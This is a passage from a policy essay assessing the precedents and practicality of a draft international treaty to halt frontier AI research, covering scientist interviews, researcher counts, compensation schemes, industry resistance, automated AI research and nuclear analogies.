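The smallpox committee and most arms treaties offer little precedent for changing controls by a vote that binds every member, but drug control offers more. Under the UN's 1961 convention on narcotic drugs, a commission of 53 states can put a new substance under control on the advice of the World Health Organization, and the decision binds all parties. The commission can also impose provisional controls while it waits for that advice. In December 2020 it moved cannabis out of the strictest category by 27 votes to 25. Similarly, if members of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals cannot all agree, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for everyone, including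 those who voted against.

Existing international bodies can redraw categories and bind states that disagree. But they classify chemicals that any competent laboratory can identify, and the drug convention lets countries allow scientific research on the substances it controls. Many more states also take part in their decisions. The draft would let one official immediately make a line of research illegal in every member state, and the measure could lapse before a parliament had debated it. Only the United States and China would have a decisive say in the rule, but a physicist in Brazil could face penalties under it.

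### Interviews by a rival state

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections that were intrusive in some respects. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, each could station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for thirteen years. The inspectors could weigh the larger vehicles that came out and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the plant. The START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals can agree to invasive monitoring despite deep mistrust.

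Interviews have precedents too. Chemical weapons inspectors have an explicit right to question staff at the sites they visit, and IAEA inspectors may interview operators when they look for undeclared nuclear material. But these inspectors work for international organisations and ask about a particular facility. In the draft, the American and Chinese governments would conduct the interviews and would choose people for what they know, including people who have left the field. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are not a precedent for that, because the companies invited them and no foreign government sent them.

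States have questioned another country's scientists on a large scale only after defeating that country. Scher and colleagues cite the Alsos Mission, which captured German nuclear scientists at the end of the Second World War, and Project Overcast, which recruited German rocket engineers. Later, in 2002, the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists in private. None of these cases is evidence that a great power would let other states question its own civilians.

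The Iraqi case also shows a weakness in a safeguard in the draft that has the researcher's home government present at the interview. If that government were running a secret project, the researcher would have to reveal it in front of the government's representative. Iraqi officials had sat in on earlier interviews, which is why the Security Council insisted on private ones.

The draft does not specify whether a researcher may refuse to answer. The US Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves, and the draft would make the research in question punishable. A Chinese interviewer could also learn an American company's methods, or find out which of its former employees might be open to recruitment. Scher suggests lie detectors as an additional check, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

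### The number of people who matter

Scher and colleagues' main reply is that few people can advance frontier AI. They added up the contributors named for six leading models, from 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 to 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2, and got 2,708. They raised the figure to about 5,000 to include companies that do not publish such lists. The group that matters most may be smaller. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant computing budget to build a frontier model.

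Other ways of counting give much larger numbers:

| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

If one interviewer can see 250 people a year, interviewing everyone once a year would take 20 interviewers for the first group and 280 for the second. For five million people it would take 20,000.

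The figure of 5,000 is a reasonable estimate of how many people could build a leading model now, but a worse estimate of how many might find a cheaper way to train one. Many of the methods in Barnett's study needed only modest hardware, and anyone with a good idea can enter the NanoGPT contest. A list of today's experts would also leave out next year's graduates. In the later paper, Scher puts the relevant population at tens of thousands, which seems more realistic.

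The small number of researchers does make it harder for a government to hire the best of them for a secret programme without anybody noticing, as Barnett notes. Scher expects a criminal ban to cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the estimate speculative. For 5,000 people, that would be equivalent to 50 to 500 still working. They would have no large clusters or open collaboration, but the upper end is well above Luan's 150.

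### Paying scientists to do something else

Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) as a precedent for monitoring researchers' jobs. It opened in Moscow in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work and in touch with colleagues abroad. The fear was that scientists whose institutes could no longer pay them would sell their skills to a country that wanted a bomb. The centre's founders included the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia, and its grants supported tens of thousands of people.

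Some evidence suggests that payments of this kind helped. In 2005 Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian scientists, about a fifth of whom said they would consider working in countries such as Iran or North Korea. Scientists with Western grants were less likely to say they would. But they were answering a hypothetical question, and the scientists who won grants may also have been more employable.

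The ISTC resembles the draft only to a limited extent. It learned what scientists were doing because they voluntarily applied to it for money. It did not forbid anyone's research or track scientists who did not apply. Most applicants came from institutes that governments already knew about, and in a collapsed economy even a small grant was worth having. The ISTC also depended on the host country's goodwill. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave, and the centre later moved to Kazakhstan.

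AI researchers would lose some of the best-paid jobs in the world. For a government to pay each of them $1 million a year to work on something else would cost $5 billion a year for 5,000 people, which the United States and China could afford, and $70 billion a year for 70,000. The ISTC is therefore a useful precedent for compensating a small group of known experts, which the draft might well need to do, but a weak one for watching people who don't want to cooperate.

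### Restraint in a central industry

States have shut down profitable lines of business before. The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful example, but the chemicals it phased out were a small part of their makers' business, and those companies could sell substitutes. MIRI's draft would stop the improvement of a whole technology, and that improvement would have no substitute.

Scher and colleagues try to limit the harm by letting people keep using existing models under supervision, but they concede that the agreement would still hurt industry and financial markets. Barnett expects resistance to grow as businesses and armed forces depend more on AI, and as investors build data centres expecting models to keep improving. Similar commercial pressure helped end American controls on encryption, though the industry affected was far smaller.

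A company's interests do not always rule out restraint. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public, was urging an industrywide pause. By November, the company's chief executive was calling a pause infeasible and asking for slower progress instead.

Governments would also worry about who gains from a freeze. Lewis recalls in *CEPA* that China was careful in conventional arms talks to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A halt to new training would preserve the lead of the country with the best existing models. Its rival might therefore refuse the halt or cheat on it, and successful cheating could bring far larger gains than smuggling banned refrigerants did.

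### Research by AI systems

Every national system for controlling research assumes that people do the work. The FBI checks biologists, the NRC examines reactor operators, and British inspectors license each person who experiments on animals. At the leading AI companies, this assumption is becoming less accurate. According to Fortune, Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing over a growing share of AI development to AI, though it has not reached the point where a system designs its own successor.

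In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and choose which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models.

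Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment that fits the draft's limits uncomfortably well. The company let two AI agents loose on one branch of the NanoGPT contest, in which entrants try to reach the standard in as few training steps as possible. In two weeks they ran about 10,000 experiments and cut the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. They used about 14,000 hours of computing on H200 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s. On 16 chips that would take

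14,000 ÷ 16 = 875 hours, or about 36 days.

The improvement was only 2 percent, and the agents were adjusting a recipe that people had written. Inventing something new is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could match a recent training method that they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. That result covers one method and the models available by early October, but it suggests that in late 2026 human experts still matter a good deal for new ideas, and that vetting those experts still has some value.

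The draft would offer much less protection if AI research no longer needed human experts. Scher notes that most AI research now takes both experts and computing power, but that once AI is good enough at research, only the computing power will be necessary. Interviews would then reach fewer of the researchers, because more of them would be AIs. There would also be fewer potential whistleblowers. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, any of whom might have defected, whereas a project with three people and a thousand AI agents would have only three possible informants.

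An alternative is to license the models instead of the people. Scher suggests making chips run only approved models, but the closest precedent is the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. Scher also cites a precedent for keeping research-capable models from spreading. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, decided to add hacking software to its control list. Neither case involved a tool that could do research by itself. Deciding which models to approve is also difficult, because nobody can yet prove that a model lacks a particular ability.

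Monitoring could still work where the agents run on a company's servers. Prime Intellect's agents used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a regulator could require both companies to screen for forbidden research. Such screening would not cover a group that ran a downloaded model on its own chips. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they judged that existing AI was not obviously capable enough to advance research substantially, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That judgement looks out of date after the 2026 results. A treaty signed now would probably also have to monitor everyday AI use, on clusters much smaller than those used for training.

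### Does the lack of precedent matter?

The lack of a close precedent is not enough reason to dismiss an international regime for AI research, because nuclear inspection had none in 1945 either. The nearest was probably the work of the Allied commissions that searched Germany for weapons after the First World War, but they were inspecting a defeated country. In 1946 the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Yet the IAEA now monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with the help of over 1,400 surveillance cameras.

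*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to several of them, the shock of the atomic bomb briefly made radical proposals respectable, and a comparable shock might do the same for AI. In another, Mauricio Baker argues that verifying compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear treaties if governments concentrate on chips and develop verification methods early. Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it can also reveal which policies won't work.

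Critics of the nuclear analogy, whom Hatz also reviews, point out, among other differences, that AI is software with thousands of ordinary uses, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger. Lewis adds that nuclear agreements began with a fear that leaders on both sides shared after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and considers calls for an AI treaty premature. Nuclear inspection is also a selective precedent, because it is famous partly for having succeeded. The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers a technology that is easier to hide, still has no inspectors after half a century.

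The nuclear example is a good answer to doubts about politics. Governments that now refuse foreign interviewers or a council with the power to bind them might accept both after a bad enough scare. The example is a much weaker answer to doubts about detection, because a 16-chip cluster would be no easier to find if the US or Chinese government changed its mind. Baker's argument relies on chips for the same reason, and the tenfold gain is a problem because a secret project would need fewer chips.

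Nuclear diplomats also had more time. Twelve years passed between Hiroshima and the founding of the IAEA, and another thirty before the Soviet Union let American inspectors into its missile bases. Over those decades, the amount of plutonium in a bomb changed too little to affect the inspectors' calculations. If AI training kept becoming three times more efficient each year for twelve years, which is far from certain, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 500,000.
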